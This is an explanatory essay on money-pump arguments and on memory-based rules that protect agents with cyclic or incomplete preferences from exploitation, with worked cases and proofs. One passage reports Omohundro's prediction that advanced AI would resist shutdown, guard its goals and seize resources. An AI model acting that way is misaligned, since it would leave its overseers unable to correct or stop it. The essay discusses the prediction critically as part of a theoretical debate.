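# Rules against trading back: how remembering past choices blocks exploitation, and how much memory that takes

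## How a series of trades can leave an agent worse off

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose given what they want and believe, a money pump is a series of offers that leaves an agent with something worse, by its own preferences, than what it could have kept or obtained. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Each offer can look acceptable on its own, and the loss appears only over the whole series. Philosophers have mostly used money pumps to argue that some patterns of preference are irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dynamic Choice* describes the wider problem that certain preferences can lead a person, over a series of decisions, to serve their own lasting concerns badly.

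*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example from the 1950s. A university dean has three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate holds A. He prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, B to C because it carries more prestige for a little less money, and A to B for the same reason. The dean offers to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. The candidate accepts every offer and ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then offer the same trades again.

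The candidate could protect himself by changing his preferences. A smaller change is to keep them and add a rule about past choices, such as never returning to an option he once held or turned down, or never accepting anything worse than an option he already turned down. How well such a rule works depends on which weakness the trader exploits. The candidate's preferences run in a circle, but a trader can also exploit preferences that leave some options unranked.

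### Preference, indifference and preferential gaps

Decision theorists usually define strict preference using a weaker relation, "at least as preferred as", written ≿. An agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between A and B. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap between them.

An agent that must take one of two options will take one, perhaps at random, so its choice alone does not reveal whether it is indifferent between them or has a gap in its preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes the two by making one option slightly better (sweetening it) or slightly worse (souring it). Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If a bill is added to one pot, the agent prefers that pot,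 and if a bill is removed instead, it prefers the other. The agent was indifferent between the original pots, because any small change is enough to create a preference.

Now let A be a Fabergé egg and B the agent's long-lost wedding album. Again the agent prefers neither. If we add a dollar to the egg, to make A+, the agent may still not prefer it to the album. If we instead take a dollar away, to make A−, the agent may still not prefer the album. In that case the agent has a gap between A and B. A gap has to persist through some changes like these but not all of them, so a large enough sum added to the egg could still make the agent prefer it.

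Gustafsson makes this robustness part of the definition of a gap because, without it, one could take an agent with a full ranking and relabel all its indifferences as gaps. The agent would be no easier to exploit than before, so the distinction between gaps and indifference would make no practical difference. He also assumes that if a gap survives some souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other, because the difficulty of comparing them should be symmetric. His other example of a gap is Sartre's choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country.

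Any loss the agent cares about could replace the dollar. Gustafsson defines a soured option as one that is just like the original except that it is certainly worse in some dimension the agent cares about. An agent that does not care about money loses nothing, by its own standards, when it gives money away.

### Three test cases

Three small cases, each starting with the agent in possession of A, cover the weaknesses that matter here.

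| Case | Preferences | Offers | How the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYCLE | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | A for C, C for B, B for A, at $1 a swap | It makes all three swaps and holds A again, $3 poorer |
| SOURING CASE | A ≻ A−, with gaps between B and A and between B and A− | A for B, then B for A− | It makes both swaps and holds A− when it could have kept A |
| SWEETENING CASE | A+ ≻ A, with gaps between B and A and between B and A+ | A for B, then B for A+ | It stays at A when it could have had A+ |

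The CYCLE is the dean's scheme at a lower price. It requires an agent that will pay for what it prefers. Gustafsson defends this assumption against the objection that the agent might refuse to pay for anything. He argues that an agent that prefers A to B must prefer it by some margin, however small, so it still prefers some soured version of A to B. The dollar stands for a price within that margin.

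Circular preferences can arise in ordinary ways. Suppose someone cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in their coffee and two, or between two and three, and in those comparisons prefers less sugar. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a cycle. Majority voting can also produce a cycle. If a third of a group ranks the options A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

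Language models show the same pattern. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models choose between all pairs of 50 items in each of four sets of questions, some factual and some matters of judgment. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. In nearly every combination of model and question set, a statistical test ruled out a single ranking with random noise, and the inconsistency remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of presentation fixed. They suggest that a model mixes several consistent rankings, much as a vote combines the rankings of different voters.

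Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, in 12 sets of comparisons per model. In 24 of the 60 sets, no single ranking fitted even the choices a model made more often than not. No model's choices fitted a ranking in all 12 sets, though GPT-5.2's did in ten. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers. Both teams found circular choices but offered no trades, so they did not test whether a trader could profit from the pattern.

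The SOURING CASE, whose structure Gustafsson credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang, does not depend on a circle of preferences. The agent starts with the egg. A trader offers to swap it for the album, and then offers to swap the album for the egg less a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, and if it makes both, it ends up a dollar worse off. This can happen because there is a gap in the agent's preferences between the egg and the album, and losing a dollar is not enough to make it prefer the album. If the agent had instead been indifferent between the two, it would have preferred the album to the egg less a dollar and refused the second swap.

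In the SWEETENING CASE, the second offer is the egg plus a dollar (A+). An agent that makes both swaps comes out ahead, so the mistake is to keep the egg. An agent that keeps it loses nothing it started with, so the name "money pump" fits only loosely. But as in the SOURING CASE, the agent ends up with something worse than another result it could have reached. EJT raises the case as the weak point of one proposed defence, which is to trade only for something strictly preferred to what one now holds. An agent with that policy never swaps the egg for the album, so it never gets the chance to swap the album for A+.

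Ending up with the album is not a failure in either case, because the agent does not rank it below the egg, with or without the dollar.

### Losses that preferences force and losses they merely allow

A trader who knows more than the agent can exploit almost anyone, so such exploitation need not show a fault in the agent's preferences. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. He calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. It is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but at some step the agent could just as reasonably decline.

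By this standard the CYCLE as it stands is not forcing, because an agent that looks ahead can escape it. The agent uses backward induction, working out what it would do at the last offer and then using that prediction to decide about the one before. At the third offer it would give up B and another dollar to get A back. So at the second offer it is choosing between keeping C, one dollar down, and finishing with A, three dollars down. It prefers C to A anyway, so it keeps C. At the first offer it can foresee all this, and it pays a dollar for C because it prefers C to A.

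The trader can repair the scheme by asking for the money first. Gustafsson calls this version the Upfront Money Pump:

1. The agent may pay a dollar to keep A, and the offers end.
2. If it refuses, it may swap A for B, and the offers end.
3. If it refuses again, it may swap A for C. If it turns this down too, it keeps A for nothing.

At the third offer the agent would take C, since it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus a dollar and B. The agent prefers A minus a dollar, so it pays, although refusing all three offers would have left it with A for free. The agent knows this, but it also knows that it would not refuse the third offer. Circular preferences therefore do force a loss on an agent that looks ahead.

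In the SOURING CASE, the agent can keep the egg at the first offer or the album at the second without acting against a preference. This makes it a poor scheme for the trader, since the agent may stop halfway and leave the trader with an egg in place of an album. Looking ahead is less decisive for the agent than in the CYCLE, because the gap prevents it from predicting what it will choose at the second offer. Gustafsson thinks that a careful agent would still refuse the first swap, because accepting might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and cannot lead to anything better than A. The same caution favours the first swap in the SWEETENING CASE, where the possible results are B and A+, neither of which is worse than keeping A. He also constructs a longer series that forces a loss even on a careful agent with gaps. That argument assumes that only the options still open should bear on a choice,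 so a rule that takes past choices into account is incompatible with it.

To stop the CYCLE, a rule must at some point make the agent refuse a swap it prefers. In the SOURING CASE and the SWEETENING CASE, the rule only has to settle choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

### Expected utility and the argument about AI

The preferences in all three cases conflict with the standard model of rational choice, expected-utility maximization. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces it with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each result by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3. Expected utility replaces the money with utilities, which are numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and the known chances with the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act *a*,

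EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ), summed over all states *s*,

where Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief that the world is in state *s*, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. An expected-utility maximizer chooses the act with the highest total, or at least behaves as if it did.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness excludes gaps, which are pairs of options where the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C, which excludes cycles. Independence and continuity govern preferences between gambles. Utilities can't represent a cycle because no numbers can make A higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A. They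 can't represent a gap either, because one of any two numbers is higher or they are equal, and equal utilities mean indifference.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned this theory into a prediction about AI. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, argued that any agent that does not behave like an expected-utility maximizer can lose resources for no benefit. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Markets and natural selection gradually remove only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. Omohundro argued that an AI that could inspect and rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness and remove each one, unless doing so took too many resources, until it behaved as a maximizer. He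 expected such systems to be dangerous unless people designed them with great care, and thought that even a chess-playing machine would resist shutdown, protect its goals from change and seize resources.

EJT objects that the theorem doesn't mention losses. The step from avoiding losses to satisfying the axioms rests on money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions, and Omohundro's version overlooked gaps in an agent's preferences. An agent with such gaps can avoid the loss by remembering what it has turned down and never choosing anything strictly worse, so it doesn't have to close its gaps or become a maximizer. Bales also rejects the inference from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility, but his reason is that nobody has found a true money pump against agents that violate continuity. The nearest case is an agent that will pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small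 risk, and such an agent suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales is less sure that Omohundro's conclusion fails because of gaps. He suspects that the money-pump argument against gaps succeeds for predicting how an advanced AI would behave.

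## The rules that consult past choices, stated exactly

EJT's defence relies on an agent that remembers what it has turned down and lets this limit what it does next. This removes a premise of the argument against cycles, which, as *A confusion about preference orderings* points out, assumes that an agent's earlier trades don't affect whether it now wants to swap what it holds for a slightly worse version of what it began with. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes a similar assumption in Gustafsson's book as a denial that agents have any memory.

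An agent that remembers its past choices still needs a rule to protect it from exploitation. The rule specifies what the agent looks up before a choice, what it compares, and what it records afterwards. The no-return rule, the no-worse-than-rejected rule and the whole-plan rule differ on these points and lead to different results in the test cases.

In every trade, the agent holds one option and a trader offers another. The agent ends up with one of the two, and the other counts as turned down, whether the agent refused it or gave it up. If a rule permits both options, the agent takes the one it strictly prefers. If it has no strict preference, it may take either.

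### The no-return rule

A common reply to the money pump is that a victim with a memory would refuse the swap that completes the circle. The no-return rule is the simplest way to put that reply into practice:

1. Read the record, which is a list of the options turned down so far.
2. If the offered option is on the list, refuse it.
3. Otherwise choose by preference, and add the option not chosen to the list.

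The list includes everything the agent once held and has given up. The agent checks only whether two options are the same, so a clerk who knew nothing of its preferences could apply the rule. But the rule also blocks harmless returns. An agent that swapped the egg for the album could not take the egg back, even for free.

### The no-worse-than-rejected rule

EJT reaches this rule by way of the SOURING CASE, where a narrow policy is enough: having swapped the egg for the album, keep the album. The general version covers any option X that the agent has previously turned down: "I will not choose any option that I strictly disprefer to X". As a procedure:

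1. Read the record of options turned down.
2. Compare both available options, the one held and the one offered, with everything on the record. Rule out either of them if the agent strictly prefers something on the record to it.
3. Choose by preference from what remains, and add the other option to the record.

Keeping what one has counts as choosing it, so the rule can forbid the agent from refusing a trade as well as from making one. The agent may go back to something it gave up, since no option is strictly worse than itself. But it may have to refuse an option it has never seen if that option is worse than something on the record.

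EJT proposes the rule for agents that have transitive strict preferences, know in advance what trades they will be offered, and can use backward induction. EJT argues that such an agent never has to act against a strict preference to obey the rule. Circular preferences are not transitive, so the CYCLE tests the rule on an agent it was not proposed for.

### The whole-plan rule

The whole-plan rule comes from work on a different problem, how agents should choose when their beliefs are too indefinite for exact probabilities. In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, Weatherson reviewed attempts to extend standard decision theory to such agents, judged all of them incoherent, and proposed a more modest alternative. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, states a rule that Weatherson calls "Caprice". It represents an agent's state of mind as a set of pairs, each containing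 a probability function and a utility function. An act is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one pair.

Williams applies Caprice to Alpha, a man who cares only about himself and is about to enter a strange machine. Someone will come out, but there is no settled fact about whether that person will be Alpha. Alpha can invest perhaps $100 now to secure thousands of dollars for whoever emerges. If that person is Alpha, investing has a utility of 100 and refusing has a utility of 10. If it is someone else, investing has a utility of −100 and refusing has a utility of −90. Each option is best on one of these views, so Caprice permits both. Williams observes that always investing would satisfy the rule just as well as sometimes investing and sometimes refusing.

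Thornley later used the name "Caprice Rule" for a rule under which an agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a strictly preferred result, and chooses arbitrarily among the sequences that are left. An agent with gaps has several utility functions, and it strictly prefers one option to another when the first is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. It has a gap between two options when the functions disagree, as when one puts the egg above the album and another puts the album above the egg.

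This is close to Weatherson's rule but not identical. Suppose an agent has two utility functions and three options, which score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. The compromise option is never the best on either function, so Weatherson's rule excludes it. Thornley's allows it, because neither of the others is at least as good on both functions. The rules can also differ in the other direction. If one option scores 10 and 0 and another scores 10 and 5, Weatherson's rule permits both, since they tie for best on the first function, while Thornley's excludes the first option. The whole-plan rule uses Thornley's test:

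1. List every sequence of choices that is still open, with its final result.
2. Rule out each sequence whose result is strictly worse than the result of another.
3. Pick one of the remaining sequences, write it down, and follow it.

The agent must remember either its plan or the results it passed up, because the options that justified its plan can become unavailable. In the SOURING CASE, it may plan to take the album and keep it. By the time the trader offers the egg less a dollar, the original egg is no longer available. If the agent now considers only its remaining options, it compares the album with the egg less a dollar and prefers neither. It could therefore take the egg less a dollar, although it had ruled out that result at the start.

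*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, that uses the second kind of memory. The agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given what is still available. It then picks any of these plans whose result was not strictly worse, at an earlier point, than the result of another of them. This lets the agent reconsider at every step while still taking its earlier options into account. Williams discusses two solutions to a similar problem with Caprice. An agent can stay undecided and keep a record of its choices so that those it makes at different times do not conflict, or it can make up its mind arbitrarily when it has to act.

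### Results in the test cases

The no-return rule's results depend on whether the egg less a dollar counts as the same option as the egg, so the table gives the rule two rows. In the first, any difference in money makes a new option, while in the second, the agent ignores small differences in money when it checks its list. The agent looks ahead only under the whole-plan rule. Where a cell lists several results, the rule allows all of them.

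| Rule | CYCLE | SOURING CASE | SWEETENING CASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-return, counting money | A, $3 poorer, and the trader can start again | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| No-return, ignoring money | B, $2 poorer | A or B | A or B |
| No-worse-than-rejected | C, $1 poorer; a further offer can leave nothing permitted | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Whole-plan | No plan permitted | A or B | B or A+ |

The agent fails in the SOURING CASE if it ends with A−, and in the SWEETENING CASE if it ends with A. Only the whole-plan rule prevents both failures, but it permits nothing in the CYCLE.

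### The no-return rule in the CYCLE

The agent starts with A and an empty record. Its preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and each swap costs a dollar.

The trader offers C. The agent prefers C to A, and C is not on the record, so the agent pays to switch and writes down A. The trader then offers B. The agent prefers B to C, and B is not on the record either, so the agent pays again and writes down C. Finally, the trader offers A. The agent prefers A to B but refuses the trade because A is on the record.

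The agent starts with A and ends with B, $2 poorer. It prefers A to B even before counting the money, so by its own preferences it would have done better by refusing to trade. The rule stops the swap that would have given it A back.

The rule does prevent the trader from repeating the scheme. Without it, the trader takes $3 every time round, for as long as the agent has money. The same holds for longer cycles. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes the general case, in which an agent strictly prefers each of *n* objects to the one before it and the first to the last:

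x₁ ≺ x₂ ≺ … ≺ xₙ ≺ x₁

From any starting point, the agent can move up one step at a time until it is back where it began. Under the no-return rule it can't complete the last step. Every swap it accepts must bring it an option it has not had before, and apart from the one it starts with there are only *n* − 1 of these. If no swap costs more than *f*, then

total fees ≤ (*n* − 1)*f*.

With three goods, the limit is $2 at a dollar a swap and $40 at the dean's price of $20. With ten goods at a dollar a swap, the limit is $9. A trader who leads the agent from x₁ up to xₙ collects the full amount.

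The rule therefore caps the loss without preventing it. The cap covers only the fees, and leaves out the further loss to an agent that trades all the way from x₁ to xₙ and ends with something it likes less than what it had. The cap also rises if the trader can bring in new goods that extend the cycle, since each one adds another possible fee.

An agent that follows the rule and also looks ahead can do better. In the CYCLE, it foresees that if it accepts C, it will go on to accept B and finish there, $2 poorer, because the rule will stop it from taking A back. It prefers keeping A to that outcome, so it refuses the first offer and pays nothing. With foresight but no rule, it would have expected to refuse B, so it would have accepted C and finished there, $1 poorer.

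Even this combination fails against Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, in which the trader asks for the dollar first and offers B, then C, only if the agent keeps refusing. Neither B nor C has come up before, so the no-return rule would not stop the agent from taking either. The agent therefore reasons as it would without the rule and pays the dollar to keep A.

### The no-worse-than-rejected rule in the CYCLE

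Under this rule the CYCLE begins in the same way. The agent pays a dollar for C and records A. The trader then offers B for another dollar, but the agent strictly prefers the recorded A to B, so the rule bars B. The rule allows C, which is not worse than A, so the agent keeps C and records B.

The agent prefers B to C by more than the dollar the trader was asking, so it has refused a swap it wanted. Still, it has C and is a dollar poorer, which it prefers to having A and the dollar. The last offer in the CYCLE was A in exchange for B, and the agent has no B to give.

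Now suppose the trader adds an offer of A in exchange for C and another dollar. The record contains A and B, and the agent has two options:

- It can take A, and be $2 poorer than when it started. That is strictly worse than the A it gave up at the beginning, when it still had the money. The rule bars it.
- It can keep C. But it has just turned down B, and it strictly prefers B to C even at the price asked. The rule bars this too.

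There is nothing else it can do. The agent will end up either with A or with C, and both break the rule.

This outcome does not depend on the fee. Suppose the trader asks for no second dollar and returns the first one. A is then exactly as good as the A on the record, so the rule allows it, and the agent must take it because the rule bars C. The agent has now turned down C as well, so the record contains all three goods. A is worse than C, C is worse than B, and B is worse than A, so whichever good the trader offers next, the rule bars both taking it and refusing it.

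An agent with circular preferences is therefore sometimes unable to obey the rule. One repair would be to apply the rule only to swaps, so that the agent may always keep what it has. In the example above, the agent would then stay with C and would have lost only a dollar. But it would be keeping something strictly worse than an option it turned down, which the rule was meant to prevent.

The same rule works very well against the Upfront Money Pump. If the agent refuses to pay the dollar, it has turned down A less a dollar, which it prefers to B, so the rule bars B when the trader offers it. The agent refuses B and adds it to the record. It prefers B to C, so the rule bars C as well. Keeping A is allowed throughout, because the agent prefers A to both options it has turned down. It finishes with A and has paid nothing. An agent that looks ahead can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay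 at the start. The drawback is that the agent must choose against its preferences once, at the last offer, where it keeps A although it prefers C.

The agent has the same preferences and follows the same rule in both schemes. The trader can push it into a dead end in one scheme but gets nothing in the other, because the agent has turned down different options by the time each offer arrives.

### The whole-plan rule in the CYCLE

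Under the whole-plan rule, the agent compares all the outcomes it could stop at. In the CYCLE there are four: A for $0, C for $1, B for $2, and A for $3. It prefers C for $1 to A for $0, B for $2 to C for $1, A for $3 to B for $2, and A for $0 to A for $3. Each outcome is strictly worse than one of the others, so the rule excludes all four before the agent makes any trade.

Gustafsson notes this difficulty for any rule that requires an agent to choose an option to which it prefers no other. He considers a weaker test, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes an option X only if the agent prefers some option Y both to X and to everything that X beats. In the CYCLE, the rule excludes buying A back (soured A), because the agent prefers keeping A for free. The agent also prefers free A to B, which is the only option that soured A beats, on a plausible assumption about how C compares with soured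 A. The rule allows free A, B and C.

The weaker test leaves the agent a permissible option, but it doesn't protect an agent that plans afresh at each step. Gustafsson shows how such an agent can still lose. It may aim for B and make the two swaps that lead there. When the trader then offers soured A for B, unsoured A is no longer available, so it no longer rules out soured A. The agent can accept the trade and end up with a worse version of what it could have kept.

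*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* suggests a strategy that closes this gap. The agent looks at the whole series, aims only for results in which nobody has pumped it, and sticks to its plan. The post's example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and who refuses to trade with a person trying to exploit this. The strategy allows the agent to choose against a preference along the way if the plan requires it. In the CYCLE, the strategy is sure to prevent only the full circle. An agent that plans to stop at B and does so still ends up $2 poorer, with something it likes less than A.

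### The SOURING CASE

Suppose the agent has swapped the egg for the album, and its record contains the egg. The trader offers the egg less a dollar.

If the agent identifies options by everything it cares about, including money, the soured egg counts as a new option and the no-return rule allows it. The agent has no preference between the album and the soured egg, so it may accept the trade and lose a dollar. If the agent just lists "the egg", the soured egg counts as a return, and the agent keeps the album.

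The same question affects the CYCLE. Gustafsson writes its last swap as one from B to A−, with the fees included in the option. On that description, the agent never returns to A. It moves to a slightly poorer version of A, then a poorer version of C, and so on without end, so the (*n* − 1)*f* limit is useless because *n* is unbounded. The limit holds only if the agent can recognise A with less money as A. What it would have to store to do this is a separate problem.

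The no-worse-than-rejected rule bars the soured egg whether or not it counts as the same egg, because the agent strictly prefers the egg to the egg less a dollar. This rule requires the agent to compare options by preference, while the no-return rule requires only a check for sameness. But a trader can't get around the no-worse-than-rejected rule by relabelling an option or adding a scratch to it.

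### The SWEETENING CASE

Ignoring money helps the no-return rule in the SOURING CASE but harms it here. If the agent has swapped the egg for the album and counts the egg plus a dollar as the egg, the rule bars it from trading the album for the egg plus a dollar. The rule would still bar the trade if the trader added enough money to make the agent strictly prefer the egg with the money to the album. To avoid this, the agent would have to treat soured versions as the same option and sweetened versions as new options, so it would need to know which changes make an option worse. Its rule would then be close to the no-worse-than-rejected rule.

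That rule does not solve the problem either. When the trader offers the album, the agent's record is empty, so the rule does not forbid keeping the egg. If the agent keeps the egg, the album goes on the record, but the egg is not worse than the album, so the agent has still obeyed the rule. It has nevertheless missed the egg plus a dollar, which it never turned down because the trader never got as far as offering it.

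A habit of accepting swaps whenever the agent has no preference works in the SWEETENING CASE but fails in a mirror image of it. In the SWEETENING CASE, the agent would accept the album, and the trader would then offer it the better egg. In the mirror image, the agent again holds the egg and the trader offers the album, but if the agent accepts, the offers end. If it refuses, the trader offers the album plus a dollar (B+) in exchange for the egg. An agent with this habit ends with the plain album when it could have had B+, which it strictly prefers.

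At the opening offer, the two cases look the same to an agent that consults only its past. It holds the egg, the offer is the album, and the record is empty. Let *p* be the probability that it keeps the egg. In the SWEETENING CASE it fails with probability *p*, and in the mirror case with probability 1 − *p*. If the two cases are equally likely, its overall chance of failure is

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

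whatever *p* is. No habit and no record can improve on that, because the information the agent lacks is about offers still to come.

The whole-plan rule uses that information. In the SWEETENING CASE the agent lists the egg, the album and the egg plus a dollar as possible results, and it rules out the plain egg because the egg plus a dollar is better. It therefore makes the first swap and finishes with the album or the egg plus a dollar. In the mirror case it rules out the plain album, so it keeps the egg at the opening offer. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls an agent opportunistic if it neither accepts sure losses nor forgoes sure gains. To meet that standard, an agent must look back to avoid the loss in the SOURING CASE and ahead to secure the gain in the SWEETENING CASE.

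An agent can look ahead even when it is uncertain about the offers. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the trader will offer the better egg once the agent has the album, and that it would accept such an offer with probability *q*. Taking the album is then a gamble that yields the better egg with probability 0.5*q* and the album otherwise. The agent compares that gamble with keeping the egg and takes whichever it prefers. If there is a gap between them, it may keep the egg, and it then passes up only a chance of something better.

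## Why the rule protects an agent with gaps in its preferences

In the CYCLE, the no-worse-than-rejected rule made the agent refuse a swap it wanted, and one more offer then left it with no permitted option. EJT argues that neither can happen to an agent whose strict preferences are transitive, however many gaps its preferences have.

### The proof with foresight

Besides transitivity, the proof assumes that the agent knows its offers in advance and can use backward induction.

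Suppose the agent can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. If both B and C are strictly worse than A, the agent foresees that going on will leave it worse off whichever it picks, so it takes A. So if it goes on, at least one of B and C is not strictly worse than A.

The rule does not make the agent act against a strict preference at the later choice. To do that, it would have to bar B, because A ≻ B, and leave only C, although the agent prefers B to C. But A ≻ B and B ≻ C give A ≻ C, so both B and C would be worse than A, and the agent would not have gone on to the later choice.

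EJT notes that the proof extends to longer series. A general version relies on transitivity and foresight. Let *r* be something the agent turned down, *b* an option the rule bars because *r* ≻ *b*, and *c* an option the rule permits. If the agent preferred *b* to *c*, then *r* ≻ *b* ≻ *c* would give *r* ≻ *c* by transitivity, and the rule would bar *c* too. So an agent with transitive preferences never prefers a barred option to a permitted one. The remaining danger is that the rule bars everything. An agent with foresight can avoid this by staying away from choices where every option is worse than something it gave up to get there.

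When the agent looks ahead, it has to compare each possible result with everything it would be giving up. Suppose it can take an egg, take a painting, or go on to choose between the egg less a dollar and the painting less a dollar, with gaps between every version of the egg and every version of the painting. If it goes on, neither the egg nor the painting is certain to be better than what it ends up with. An agent that looks only for a certain loss against a single alternative may therefore go on, and the rule will then bar both remaining options. Comparing each result with both the egg and the painting prevents this, because the agent sees at the start that each result is worse than one of them and rejects both results.

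### When the agent can always keep what it has

EJT's proof assumes the agent has foresight because continuing can mean losing A and facing only bad options. In ordinary trading, an agent that refuses an offer keeps what it has, so the rule is safe even for an agent that knows nothing about future offers.

To see why, consider the condition that the agent does not strictly prefer anything on its record to what it now holds. This is true at the start, when the record is empty. Let H be the current holding and X the next offer.

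- **The agent prefers X to H.** The rule permits the trade. If the agent preferred some recorded option R to X, then R ≻ X ≻ H would give R ≻ H, which contradicts the condition. The agent takes X and records H, and it prefers neither H nor any older entry to X.
- **The agent prefers H to X.** It refuses and records X, which it does not prefer to H.
- **The agent prefers neither.** If it prefers something on the record to X, the rule bars X and the agent keeps H. Otherwise it may take either one. It does not prefer the option it records to the one it ends up with, and the same goes for the older entries.

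The condition therefore holds after every offer, regardless of the number or order of offers. The rule never makes the agent pass up something it prefers, and the agent never ends up with anything strictly worse than an option it once held or turned down.

The argument fails for circular preferences because R ≻ X ≻ H does not imply R ≻ H. Once the agent in the CYCLE has paid for C, the recorded option is A, the offer is B and the holding is C. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C. The condition therefore holds, but the rule still bars the better offer. When the agent refuses B, it records B, which it prefers to C, so the condition then fails too.

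Ruling out cycles does not repair the argument. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. It may trade A away for C. If the trader then offers B in exchange for C, the rule forbids the agent from accepting because it gave up A, which it prefers to B. The agent must therefore refuse B even though it prefers B to C.

The guarantee also covers only strict losses, so a trader can still make money from a gap. Suppose the agent has two utility functions and a dollar is worth one point on each. The egg scores 100 on both, while the album scores 110 on one and 90 on the other. The trader could charge $9 to swap the egg for the album. The album less $9 scores 101 and 81, so there is still a gap between that and the egg, and the agent may accept. The rule then stops the agent from trading back, even for free, because it would have the egg and $9 less than it started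 with. The trader might be able to charge again for swaps involving other goods, but the agent will never end up with something strictly worse than the egg.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

An agent with this guarantee can still miss the better egg in the SWEETENING CASE, because the guarantee covers only options the agent has held or turned down. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen set out to show that an agent with gaps can avoid missed gains as well as losses. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, also works for some preferences that are not transitive.

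It builds on a rule from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, who argues that transitivity can demand comparisons an agent has no grounds to make. His example is a teacher who knows only the range in which each student's ability falls:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

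The teacher treats two students as level in a subject when their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and level with him in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is clearly better than the other in one subject. Ann and Carol are level in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may do so but doesn't have to.

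Bradley instead requires Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, which forbids any cycle of "at least as preferred as" comparisons that contains a strict preference. The teacher's ranking meets this requirement. Bradley's choice rule, Strong Maximality, first drops every option that the agent strictly disprefers to another. It then drops every option that the agent ranks equally with a dropped one, and repeats this second step until there are no more to drop. In the teacher's case, the rule drops Bob because the teacher prefers Ann, and then Carol because she ranks equally with Bob. Bradley proves that, for finite sets of options, the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent. If preferences are transitive, the second step drops nothing further, so the rule removes only options that are strictly worse than another available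 option.

Dynamic Strong Maximality applies this to plans and adds a look backwards. At each choice, the agent does the following:

1. List the plans still open. A plan specifies what to do at every later choice, including after each possible chance event.
2. Apply Strong Maximality to the list.
3. Among the plans that survive, drop any whose result was strictly worse than that of a plan open earlier.
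4. Follow any plan that is left.

In the SOURING CASE, the second step rules out the soured egg at the start. After the agent swaps the egg for the album, the second step no longer rules out the soured egg, because the agent has no preference between it and the album. The third step then rules it out, because the soured egg is worse than the egg the agent could have kept.

The rule uses the past only to narrow a choice that the agent's present preferences leave open, so it never makes the agent act against those preferences. It does conflict with the view that past options should not affect a choice, and Gustafsson's argument against preference gaps depends on that view.

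### What the theorems establish

Petersen proves results for agents that look ahead in different ways. A naive agent picks its favourite plan again at every choice and assumes it will carry that plan out. A sophisticated agent uses backward induction and considers only plans it expects to follow. A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it later prefers something else. Petersen needs no special theorem for the resolute agent, because it never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start.

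Proposition 2 concerns naive agents that know exactly what will happen after each choice. If such an agent finds a plan acceptable now, it will still find the plan acceptable while carrying it out. Conversely, if it later finds some way of continuing acceptable, it would have accepted that plan at the start. The agent can therefore reach exactly the results that Strong Maximality allows when it compares every result in the whole series.

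Proposition 3 extends this consistency to series that include chance events. It assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A coin toss meets this condition, but the contents of a box do not if someone fills it based on a prediction of the agent's next move.

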